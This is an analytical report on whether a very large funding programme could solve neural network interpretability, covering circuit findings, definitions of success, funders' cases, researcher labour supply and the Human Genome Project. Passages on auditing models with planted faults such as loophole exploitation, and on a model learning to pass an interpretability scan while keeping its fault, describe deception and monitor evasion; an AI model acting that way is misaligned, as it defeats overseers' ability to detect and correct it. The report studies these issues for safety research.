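# Would a Very Large Funding Programme Solve Neural Network Interpretability?

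## What solving interpretability would mean, and who has called for large sums

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers that no person chose. Developers write the general structure and a training procedure, which adjusts the numbers over a huge number of examples until the outputs are good enough. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks. Their developers know how they trained these models but usually cannot explain why a model gave one answer rather than another.

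Mechanistic interpretability ("interpretability" from here on) tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, and not only by its inputs and outputs. The field is small compared with the industry that builds these networks, and several people have argued that it should get far more money. Governments have funded the sequencing of the human genome, maps of brains and fusion machines through megaprojects, which are research programmes that cost billions of dollars and have one stated goal. Whether a megaproject would work for neural networks depends a good deal on what "solving" interpretability means, and the people calling for the money do not all mean the same thing.

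### From weights to circuits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which changes them a little. Training sets the model's weights, which are numbers that stay the same whatever text comes in. The activations are the numbers the layers produce while processing a particular text.

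A neuron is a small unit in a layer. In the simplest design it multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and puts the sum through a fixed function *f*:

*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

Here the *x*'s are incoming activations, the *w*'s are weights, *b* is another trained number, and *a* is the neuron's own activation. A feature is a property of the input or of the model's reasoning, such as "this text is inside quotation marks", that some pattern of activations represents. One neuron may represent a feature on its own or, according to the superposition hypothesis, many neurons may represent it together while also representing other features. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation.

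Language models also contain attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each earlier token has a key and a value, and the current token has a query. When the query matches a key, the head copies that token's value to the current token.

For a circuit small enough to follow by hand, take the way a model closes a quotation. In the programming language Python a piece of text can open with a single or a double quotation mark and must close with the same one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In one of these models, closing a quotation takes two steps:

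1. Two neurons in the first layer read the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, which makes it a quote detector. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so its sign records the type.
2. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The current token sends out a constant query, the head finds the opening mark, and it copies the type across. A double mark leads to a double mark, a single to a single.

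The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where a node is a neuron or a single channel that carries one number, and an edge is one nonzero weight. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI froze every node outside the circuit at its average value, and the model still did the task. When they instead disabled only the circuit's nodes, performance dropped sharply.

Their second circuit is more interesting, because the explanation predicted a mistake. The task is to close a Python list with one square bracket if the list is flat and with two if it is nested. The model has a detector whose value *aᵢ* is high when token *i* is an opening bracket. An attention head then attends about equally to all *n* tokens so far, which means that it takes an average:

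*d* = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *aₙ*) / *n*

A later head applies a threshold, so the model writes two closing brackets only if *d* is high enough. Because *d* is an average, it shrinks as the list gets longer. In an example with invented numbers, two opening brackets give 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.04 among 50. A long enough nested list should therefore fall below the threshold, and the model should leave out the second closing bracket. This happened in both the isolated circuit and the complete model, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. A stray opening bracket in a comment before the list caused the opposite error.

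Few explanations of language model behaviour are this complete, but the conditions were favourable. Gao and colleagues chose tasks that seemed simple and spent roughly a researcher-day on each circuit. Models with so few connections need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers expect that nobody will ever build a leading model this way. Even the explanation of the quotation circuit leaves things out. It uses 9 of the 41 connections between the circuit's main components and the rest of the network, and some of the nodes take on other meanings when the model reads code outside the task. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), goes into finer detail by attaching readable conditions, such as being inside a double-quoted span, to single weights in the same circuit.

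Researchers also find circuits in large commercial models, though in a rougher form. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives an example in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" together with "capital" triggers "Austin". Anthropic had found only a few such circuits by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

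### Every number, and little understanding

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can read all of them and record every activation while the model runs, whereas neuroscientists have no comparable access to the brain. With full access to a model, one might expect that explaining it would take only patience.

In a narrow sense, a network's arithmetic already explains every word of its output, but it does so at the wrong level. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares this to explaining a car's differential, the gearing that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds, by starting from quantum fields. Someone who asks how a differential works wants to hear about the gears. The website accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the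 risks of advanced AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares use Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as a contrast. Deep Blue also contained many numbers and generated many more as it ran. Its engineers had put the numbers there for a purpose, so they could have told you what each one meant, that it meant nothing else, and roughly how changing it would affect the program's play. Knowing that a number is somehow connected with a concept is much weaker, and Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a biochemist's suspicion that a protein is involved in Parkinson's disease.

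They illustrate the gap with a successful piece of interpretability research. Language models used to answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, had gathered statistics on what kinds of text most strongly drove each activation in a smaller model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When they asked the model which number was larger, some of the strongest activations had summaries about the September 11 attacks, calendar dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but pointed out that the same bug in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix.

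Deep Blue is a strict standard and may be the wrong one. People designed its numbers to have clear meanings, and training isn't guaranteed to produce numbers like that. Gao and colleagues allow that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description fits. A full account of such a model might then exist but be too long for anyone to use.

### What "solved" could mean

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president, and later the UK parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the opacity of AI models. Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false, and a partner at the firm later conceded the point, as *If Anyone Builds It* recounts. The firm had not said what would make the claim true. People use "solving interpretability" in at least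 three senses, and each needs its own test.

The strongest meaning of solving interpretability is full explanation, a complete and checkable account of how a model produces its behaviour. People who have the account but not the model should be able to predict what the model does on new inputs, including where it fails, and say which weights to change for a given effect. The model should also behave as before if researchers switch off everything the account leaves out. The quotation circuit comes close to passing these tests on its one task, but a full explanation would have to pass them on everything the model does.

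Recent figures show how far one current model is from being fully explained. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model of moderate size. They switched a neuron off, used its description to guess what its strong activations would have been, and put the guesses back in. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could in principle repair. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of activations among one large class of neurons raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Both are good results for such short descriptions. A full explanation would also have to cover the missing 27% and the 2.9%, and it is not obvious how errors of that size build up over a whole network. The two best-known company teams no longer make full explanation their main aim. Nanda, Engels and colleagues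 (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced the change at Google DeepMind, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, did so at Anthropic.

Reliable detection is a less demanding goal, which requires tools that find specific faults, such as deception, with known error rates. Amodei's "MRI for AI" would be such a tool, a scan with a high probability of revealing whether a model tends to lie, seek power or give in to users who try to bypass its safeguards. Researchers would not need to understand fully how the scan worked, as long as its results were right often enough and they knew how often.

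The error rates matter more than they may seem to. Suppose that a tool reads a million conversations, of which 100 contain deception. Suppose too that it catches 95% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will raise about 10,000 false alarms and 95 true ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. (The figures are invented, but deception is presumably rare in ordinary use, and any rare fault has this problem.)

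Amodei describes an exercise that could be developed into a test of reliable detection. A red team at Anthropic planted a fault in a model, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes in its tasks, and several blue teams tried to find out what was wrong. Multiple blue teams succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. A proper test would repeat the exercise over many models, include healthy ones, and keep the auditors from knowing which were which. Anthropic's blue teams knew there was a fault to find, so the exercise could not measure the rate of false alarms. The test should also include faults that arose by accident, since planted ones may be easier to spot. Amodei adds that developers should be very reluctant to train a model against the results of the scan, because the model may then learn to pass the scan while keeping the fault.

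The weakest aim is partial evidence, meaning tools that often help investigators but carry no guarantee. A fair test would compare how much investigators find with the tool against how much others find with the same time and money but without it, or would compare the tool with a cheap alternative. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) took the second approach, selecting individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. These results are enough for partial evidence but do not show reliable detection.

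A programme could plausibly deliver partial evidence within a year but never reach a full explanation. Whether ten billion dollars would solve interpretability therefore depends on which of these is the aim, and a funder who did not specify the aim could hardly tell afterwards whether the programme had worked.

### Who has asked for money, and why

The clearest request for a large sum comes from MIRI. If Anyone Builds It says that around 2015 its authors told a major philanthropic foundation that it absolutely should spend a billion dollars on interpretability if it could figure out how. The foundation did not. The authors would give the same advice today.

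Their reasons are mostly about the practicalities of funding. They argue that outsiders could expand interpretability much more easily than MIRI's own line of research, that a grantmaker could more easily tell good work from bad, and that researchers with a record in other areas could switch to it and do well if someone paid them. In a note, they add more bluntly that interpretability suits people with credentials that a bureaucracy can recognise, so a foundation could fund it without having to solve the problem of "giving money to weirdos", which they regard as the central difficulty in paying for basic science.

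These arguments suggest that a billion dollars would not be wasted, but not that it would be enough, and the people who make them are pessimistic about that. If Anyone Builds It guesses that interpretability has come between 1/50th and 1/5,000th of the way to where it could deal with AI's biggest problems. It also says that all the work so far has achieved less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's engineers had, though it admits that this figure was not calculated. These guesses deserve little weight, but the width of the range is informative. People who have followed the field for years could not narrow it below a factor of a hundred, which is the difference between a problem that a big programme might finish and one on which it would make little progress. They also do not think that success would make AI safe, since being able to read a model's reasoning does not by itself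 let anyone change it to their liking.

In 2025, Amodei thought AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable to deploy them while knowing so little about how they work. On the trajectory of the time, he would bet strongly on a true MRI for AI within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035, which might be too late. Anthropic aimed to reach the point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". That goal is consistent with his forecast only if detecting most problems requires much less than a full MRI. The goal also doesn't specify the complete list of problems, and without one nobody can work out whether a tool detects most of them.

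He names no sum. He urges rival companies to put more resources into interpretability, warning that Anthropic intends to use it for commercial advantage, and he invites academics and neuroscientists to join. He wants governments to make companies disclose their safety practices and to limit chip exports to China, which might give interpretability an extra year or two to catch up. He does not want a law requiring brain scans of models, because it is not yet clear what such a law should require companies to do. He also says that much of the work does not need huge computational resources. This is hard to reconcile with any plan for a megaproject, and it suggests that the shortage is at least partly one of people and ideas.

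The appeal to the US government is more conventional. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* is a memo by a fellow in one of its policy programmes. The worry there is about adoption: if officials and soldiers cannot trust AI systems, they will not use them, and the country will lose its lead. The memo has three recommendations:

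- Make interpretability a strategic priority in the national plan for AI research, and have Congress fund it through agencies such as the National Science Foundation and the defence research agency DARPA. The money could flow as grants, prizes, tax credits or promises to buy the results.
- Sign research agreements under which government experts attack AI systems to find security weaknesses and interpretability researchers help to repair them.
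- Prefer interpretable systems in federal purchasing, by counting a lack of understanding as part of a system's cost.

The memo gives no figure for the total. To reward companies for interpretability, or to buy the more interpretable product, an agency needs some way to rank systems. The author concedes that such a ranking is hard to define at present and that standard measures may be premature, which affects all three recommendations. The author proposes doing the research first and developing the measures afterwards.

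The Bau Lab's *AI Action Plan RFI*, a submission to the US government, makes a related case by likening interpretability to biochemistry. It argues that drug companies' strength comes from detailed knowledge of genes and chemistry, not from breeding new species blindly or guessing at medicines. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* compares the wartime atomic bomb programme, which cost $24 billion in today's money, with an upper estimate of $200 million for training the language model GPT-4, and argues that the government could pay for experiments with no commercial value. That proposal covers AI safety in general, so MIRI's billion is the only definite figure in this group for interpretability alone.

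### The objection that the field has no foundations

A genome project could begin because biologists agreed on what a genome was, but critics doubt that interpretability researchers have a similarly agreed object of study. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note that people often call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its members have yet to settle on basic concepts and methods. The paper discusses three questions from a 2025 survey of the field's open problems by Lee Sharkey and colleagues: how to divide a network into parts, what a feature is, and how to detect deception from the inside.

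Much interpretability research proceeds as if each network had one correct set of parts. Williams and colleagues think this assumption may be false. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as combinations of candidate features from a large dictionary. Its settings determine how coarse or fine the dictionary is, and researchers have no principled way to choose between the versions. Many treat this as a defect. Williams and colleagues answer that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without assuming that only one of these levels is real. They add that the best way to divide up a network may depend on whether the aim is to control it, predict its behaviour or detect deception.

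The word "feature" can refer either to something inside the model, such as a direction among the activations, or to what it represents in the world, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The two uses lead to different research, because researchers can study what a model represents without knowing where it is represented, or study a direction without knowing what it represents. For deception, it is unclear what to look for, because we don't know whether models have the mental states that lying requires. Researchers need some definition of deception before they can count a detector's errors.

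The dispute over parts has since sharpened. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition and has spent years on a problem that mostly did not exist. From preliminary checks of the model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main function. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the model's processing at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

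These findings deserve some caution. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single job. His colleagues Tigges et al. report that a description predicts with 95% accuracy whether its neuron will fire in a passage, but the comparison is with random text, which is easy to tell apart. Goodfire also sells interpretability tools. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the older view that single neurons are mostly unreadable, and researchers are now debating whether the neuron, where the field started, is the right unit of study.

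If Cammarata is right, a funder who had spent a billion dollars in 2023 on the most promising method of the day would have spent much of it on a detour. But if neurons really are readable, the field may be close to having the agreed unit that its critics say it lacks, and large-scale work would make more sense than it did before. The objection is also much stronger against some aims than others. A full explanation has to settle what a network's parts are, or at least give a reason why several answers are acceptable. Reliable detection needs a definition of the fault and a trustworthy way to count errors, while an investigator who wants partial evidence can use any method that works.

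### Questions for each case

Earlier programmes in genetics, neuroscience and fusion faced similar uncertainty, and some handled it much better than others. This report compares them with interpretability by using the same questions for each.

- Was the goal defined? A funder should have been able to say in advance what a finished result would look like, as one can for the quotation circuit and cannot yet for "most model problems".
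- Could anyone measure progress along the way? If only the programme's own leaders could judge how far it had come, as with a guess of 1/50th to 1/5,000th, money could go on flowing for years into work that was failing.
- Did a method already work on a small scale when the large sums arrived? Paying to repeat a working procedure a million times is a very different bet from paying for someone to invent the procedure.
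- Who controlled the money, and could they change course? MIRI's authors favoured interpretability partly because an ordinary foundation could judge it. That advantage shrinks if the people in charge have committed themselves to one method and the field then changes its mind about the basic unit.

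## What is spent now and what ten billion dollars would buy

There is no reliable total for worldwide spending on interpretability. Companies rarely disclose what a single research team costs, public grants for the field are part of larger programmes, and investment in interpretability startups pays for sales staff and software as well as research. The public figures still give a rough idea of the field's size, and they suggest that a ten-billion-dollar programme would run out of researchers to fund long before it had spent its budget.

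### People, grants and computing

About 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, going by a tally of organisations' staff pages and LinkedIn profiles, and interpretability was one of the three largest categories. The tally is partly guesswork and misses people who do this work only part of the time, and an update raised most of its figures for earlier years. 200 interpretability researchers seems a reasonable guess, though there could easily be twice as many. The number of technical safety researchers had been growing by about 21% a year, and at that rate a field takes 12 years to grow tenfold.

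Some of these people work at the leading AI companies. Anthropic, for example, calls interpretability one of its core research bets on safety in a job advertisement for its growing team. Others depend on grants, which are much smaller than MIRI's billion. Schmidt Sciences, a research funder founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, invited proposals in 2026 for a pilot programme on detecting and correcting deceptive behaviour in language models. Applicants could request between $300,000 and $1 million per project, over one to three years. Those who needed computing could ask for money or for time on the funder's own machines.

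In the Schmidt Sciences pilot, a successful tool has to beat methods that don't use a model's weights. The pilot won't pay for work on sparse autoencoders unless the researchers also check whether it helps with monitoring or steering a model. Schmidt Sciences gives no overall budget in the call, but says that signs of meaningful progress may lead to a significantly larger investment. So it is testing whether the methods work before deciding on a large sum. A programme with $2 billion a year could make 2,000 awards of the maximum size annually, but the field has only a few hundred people, too few to form 2,000 groups.

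Public money reaches the field through programmes such as AI Forge, from DARPA and the National Science Foundation, and through shared facilities such as the National Deep Inference Fabric. University researchers also work on interpretability under general computer science grants, which is one reason the public total is hard to calculate.

The cost of computing is even harder to estimate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company tracks its chip use, and IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, gives the results. In one week of July 2026, safety research used about 6% of the computing that Anthropic devoted to AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing for the part of that work that relied on AI systems.

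Anthropic considers these estimates conservative because they exclude its safety classifiers and any work that improves both safety and capability. It also says safety research often needs far less computing than training a leading model, so safety research could account for 6% of chip use and a much larger share of the staff. Interpretability is only one part of safety research, and converting the percentages into dollars would require the company's total computing bill. If a laboratory spent $10 billion a year on research computing (an invented figure), 6% would be $600 million.

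### What the price of Goodfire measures

The business press reports much bigger numbers, but these measure funds raised and company valuations. Goodfire, where Cammarata and Tigges work, raised $50 million within a year of its founding. Its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors. In February 2026 the company announced in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* that it had raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Torrence's Bloomberg report, *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*, puts the total raised at $209 million.

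A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. If the $1.25 billion includes the new money, as such figures usually do, the investors paid $150 million for 12% of the company, and the other $1.1 billion is not cash. Goodfire had at most $209 million from investors to spend over several years, and some of that was for building a product and serving customers. Adding up the field's funding also risks counting Anthropic's stake twice, as the laboratory's spending and as the startup's income.

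The $5 billion figure is even less like a research budget. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, published in November 2026, reported that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times after OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches that summer. The talks covered a possible acquisition or partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

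The price was about 24 times all the money Goodfire had raised. It would have gone to the company's shareholders and would not by itself have paid for any new experiments. An acquisition might also have reduced independent research. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will evaluate OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company, and a subsidiary could hardly do that independently.

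The talks suggest that a large company thought a small group of people and their methods might be worth billions. This matters for a funder who would be trying to hire from the same group.

### Compared with the Manhattan Project and Apollo

Ten billion dollars over five years is $2 billion a year, which is huge for interpretability but small compared with the most famous megaprojects. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the atomic bomb programme cost 0.4% of US GDP in its peak year, a share equal to about $122 billion today. At the peak of the Apollo programme, NASA took about 0.8%, or $244 billion today. The interpretability programme would cost less than 2% of the atomic bomb figure each year and less than 1% of the Apollo figure.

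These numbers are much higher than the Foundation for American Innovation's $24 billion estimate for the whole Manhattan Project, even though they cover only a single peak year. The $24 billion is adjusted for the rise in prices since the 1940s, while Berg and Ho adjust for the growth of the whole economy, which has been much greater. Ten billion dollars is about two-fifths of the project's cost when adjusted for prices, but a tiny fraction of it when adjusted for economic growth.

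A share of GDP is a good measure of how much a country was willing to sacrifice, but a poor guide to how much money a research field can use. Berg and Ho asked how much a national project could speed up the training of large models, and most of the project's money would go on chips. They estimate that by the end of 2027 it could train a model with about 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4. They still expect delays that money does not easily remove, because developers have to run smaller trials, one after another, before a very large training run. Interpretability researchers would have far less to buy with a sum on that scale, since much of their work, as Amodei says, does not need huge computing resources.

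### A budget of $10 billion over five years

The split below is only an illustration, with round numbers so that a reader who disagrees with an assumption can change it.

| Item | Five-year cost | Assumptions | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' salaries | $4.5 billion | $500,000 a year each, including benefits and overheads | 1,800 researchers for five years |
| Computing | $3 billion | 80% goes on chips at 2025 prices, the rest on power and running costs | About 53,000 Nvidia H100 chips |
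| Shared tools | $1.5 billion | 500 engineers at $400,000 a year, plus $100 million a year for hosting and test models | Common software, access to large open models, and models with known faults for testing detectors |
| Training | $1 billion | $200,000 a year each, for two years | 2,500 trainees |

The salary figure is a compromise between what universities pay, which is much less, and what the leading companies can pay, which is a good deal more. The budget includes a share for tools because reliable detection requires counting errors on a large collection of healthy and faulty models, and no single research group has much reason to build that collection for everyone else.

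Berg and Ho's estimates give a sense of how far the computing would go. They put the H100 at 2.2 × 10¹⁰ calculations per second for each dollar, so $2.4 billion of chips could do 5.3 × 10¹⁹ per second at full speed. In practice a training run gets perhaps 40% of that. Over 100 days the total is then

5.3 × 10¹⁹ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁶ calculations

or about nine times what it took to train GPT-4. It is less than half of Berg and Ho's estimate for Grok 3, the largest training run they knew of in mid-2025. Chips also improve, by about 30% a year for the same money on their assumption, so a programme that bought its machines in stages would get more.

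This is plenty of computing for studying open models in great detail, but not enough for the programme to train its own rival to the leading models year after year. Some methods would also use it up quickly. If larger sparse models, like those of Gao and colleagues, needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as equally capable ordinary models, 100 days on all the chips would produce one about as capable as an ordinary model trained with between a hundredth and a tenth of GPT-4's computing.

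The budget has no line for access to the weights of the leading commercial models, because a funder can't simply buy it. The companies would have to agree, perhaps on terms like those OpenAI has offered its four outside assessors. Without their agreement, the programme would have to study open models and hope that its findings carried over to the commercial ones.

### Why more money may mean higher pay

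The salary line assumes that the programme can hire 1,800 researchers at today's pay. If there are only about 200 in the world, it can't, at least not quickly. It would have to pay more to attract people from other jobs and to keep rival employers from hiring its staff.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of labour supply, *e*. If pay rises by 1%, the number of people willing to do the work rises by about *e*%. With *N* for the number of researchers, *w* for the pay of each one and *A* for a constant that sets the size of the field,

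*N* = *A* × *w*^*e*

The wage bill is pay times people:

*w* × *N* = *A* × *w*^(1 + *e*)

If the wage bill grows *k*-fold, then by the second equation pay grows by a factor of *k*^(1/(1 + *e*)). Substituting this into the first equation shows that the number of researchers grows by a factor of *k*^(*e*/(1 + *e*)). The two factors multiply to *k*, so for a given increase in the wage bill, the more pay rises, the less the number of researchers grows.

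In the illustrative budget, the 200 existing researchers cost $100 million a year at $500,000 each. The programme adds $900 million a year, which makes *k* = 10.

| Elasticity *e* | Researchers grow by | Number of researchers | Pay per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 times | about 430 | $2.3 million |
| 1 | 3.2 times | about 630 | $1.6 million |
| 2 | 4.6 times | about 930 | $1.1 million |
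| 5 | 6.8 times | about 1,360 | $730,000 |

At constant pay there would be 2,000 researchers. With a labour supply elasticity of 0.5, most of the extra money goes to higher pay for existing and new researchers, and the field gains about 230 people instead of 1,800. If the field already has 400 researchers, the wage bill grows only 5.5-fold, and their number rises to about 700 at the same elasticity.

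If existing employers kept their combined wage bill at $100 million while pay rose to $2.3 million per researcher, they could afford 43 researchers instead of 200. A rich company would probably raise its offers to keep its staff, which would push pay up further, but a university department could not afford to raise its own.

The model is crude. It assumes everyone is paid the same, whereas a funder could offer fellowships to newcomers without raising established researchers' pay. It also counts people rather than discoveries, and 430 well-supported researchers with plenty of computing might discover much more than twice as much as 200 do now. Higher pay is not wasted from society's point of view, since somebody receives it, but a funder who wants more research gets less of it per dollar than the salary budget suggests.

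### Evidence from defence and medicine

The classic evidence on this point is Goolsbee's (1998) study of US federal research spending, *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* Since most research spending is salaries, Goolsbee used wage data from the Current Population Survey, a large government household survey, to see how scientists' and engineers' pay moved with that spending. Pay rose significantly when spending did, particularly in occupations close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*, a column on the findings, points out that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, did not get the same increases. This makes it less likely that technical pay was simply rising everywhere.

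Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how much research a government gets for its money may be 30% to 50% too high. An estimated increase of $100 million in research would then really be about $67 million to $77 million. He also found that federal funding raises costs for employers who receive none of it. When it raises the pay of electrical engineers, for example, computer manufacturers outside the programme have to pay more for them too, and can afford less research of their own.

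His result implies a rough value for *e*. In the model, higher pay absorbs a share 1/(1 + *e*) of any small increase in the wage bill. If salaries are 60% of research spending (an assumption, since Goolsbee's summary says only that they are the majority), the loss he found matches an elasticity between about 0.8 and 1.6. A tenfold wage bill would then increase the number of researchers by a factor of about 2.8 to 4.1. This extrapolates far beyond the evidence, because federal budgets for physics did not grow tenfold in one step, and physicists of the last century may not be a good guide to machine learning researchers now. Still, it gives some reason to favour the middle rows of the table over the last one.

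The other useful case is the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research. Congress doubled its budget from about $13.6 billion in 1998 to about $27 billion in 2003, then almost stopped increasing it. Roughly three in ten applications for research grants succeeded during the doubling, but only about two in ten did by 2006. Universities had put up buildings and hired researchers expecting further growth, and those researchers kept applying after it ended.

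This was one episode without a comparison group, so we can't separate the effect of the money from everything else that happened in medical research, and success rates don't measure pay directly. It does show that a field can expand during a boom and then have more people than it can support. The NIH had grown by only about 15% a year, from a very large base. An interpretability programme that multiplied the field's wage bill by ten and stopped after five years would lead to a much sharper contraction, unless companies or governments took over the salaries.

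### Training and recruits from other fields

Supporters of a large programme can reasonably reply that the elasticity is not fixed. In the first year, a funder can only compete for people who already know how to do the work. Over several years, students can choose the subject and researchers can retrain. The supply of interpretability researchers should respond more than the supply of physicists did, because a physicist takes a decade to train, while a good machine learning engineer might become useful in interpretability within months. MIRI's case for funding the field also relies on people switching into it.

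If the elasticity rises from 0.5 in the first year to 2 in the fifth, the same tenfold wage bill pays for about 430 researchers at first and 930 by the end. This favours starting slowly, spending most of the first two years' money on training, tools and test models, and letting the salary budget grow as people become available. AI agents that can do part of a researcher's work would strengthen the case for waiting.

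Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, argued more generally that US policymakers had subsidised employers' demand for scientists without asking whether universities would train more of them. The illustrative budget has the same weakness, because it allocates only 10% to training, compared with 45% to salaries.

Moving more of the money into training would help only up to a point, because the 200 existing researchers would have to teach the trainees. If 2,500 people took two-year places, with starts spread evenly over five years, 1,000 would be in training at any time, or five for each researcher. The researchers would have little time for their own work, and the programme could well slow the field down for the first two years or so.

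## The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and produced the first nearly complete sequence of human DNA. Its budget grew slowly, so it avoided much of the hiring problem that a sudden ten billion dollars would cause in interpretability. The US government spent $28 million on genome research in 1988, while scientists were still planning the project. Annual spending did not pass $200 million until 1995 and reached $437 million in 2003, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget*.

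A genome is the complete DNA of an organism. DNA is a long chain of four kinds of chemical units, called bases, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. One copy of the human genome has about 3 billion bases. Sequencing a piece of DNA means finding the order of its bases. Genes are stretches of DNA that cells use as instructions, mostly for making proteins.

### From a $3 billion guess to a plan

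*The Human Genome Project*, Cook-Deegan's history of the project's early politics, traces the idea to Robert Sinsheimer, chancellor of the University of California at Santa Cruz. In 1984 Sinsheimer wanted to win back a $36 million donation that the university had returned when its telescope plans changed, so he proposed an institute to sequence the human genome. No donor came forward, but Charles DeLisi at the Department of Energy took up a similar idea in late 1985 and found federal money for it.

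Many biologists were hostile to the project. At a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in June 1986, the Nobel laureate Walter Gilbert put the cost at a dollar a base, or $3 billion, and many in the audience feared for their own grants. The geneticist David Botstein got applause for suggesting that the approach was too slow, comparing it to Lewis and Clark exploring the American West a millimetre at a time.

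The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, then appointed a committee that included Botstein and other sceptics. Its chairman, Bruce Alberts, had written against large targeted projects in biology. Gilbert was also a member until he resigned to start a company that would sequence the genome privately. Cook-Deegan thinks Gilbert's departure helped, because the sceptics could then redefine the project and support the new version gracefully.

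They set out that version in the National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988). The committee wanted the complete sequence eventually but advised against starting on it yet. A skilled worker could finish at most 100,000 bases a year, at $1 to $2 each, so the genome would take 30,000 person-years or more. The longest continuous stretch of human DNA that anyone had sequenced was 150,000 bases, or 0.005% of the total. The committee proposed a different order of work:

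1. Start making maps at once.
2. Pay for better sequencing methods, and test them in pilot projects of about a million bases. Each project should have the potential to improve scale or efficiency by a factor of five to ten.
3. Begin sequencing in bulk only after the technology has improved and there is a way to check quality.

To make the first kind of map, a linkage map, geneticists study families and record how often people inherit two traits or DNA markers together, which happens more often when the two are close on a chromosome. To make the second, a physical map, biologists cut the DNA into large overlapping pieces, copy each piece inside a microbe, and work out the order of the pieces. A sequencing run could read only a few hundred bases, so researchers would later need the physical map to work out where each reading belonged. Both maps would also help them find disease genes, even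 if nobody sequenced the rest of the genome. Walter Bodmer, a British geneticist, had made a similar point about the sequence in 1986, when he said that getting a man a third of the way to Mars is no good but a third of a genome would be valuable.

The committee asked for $200 million a year for 15 years, in addition to existing research budgets. It wanted scientists to compete for the money through peer review, and it advised against one or a few large production centres at that stage.

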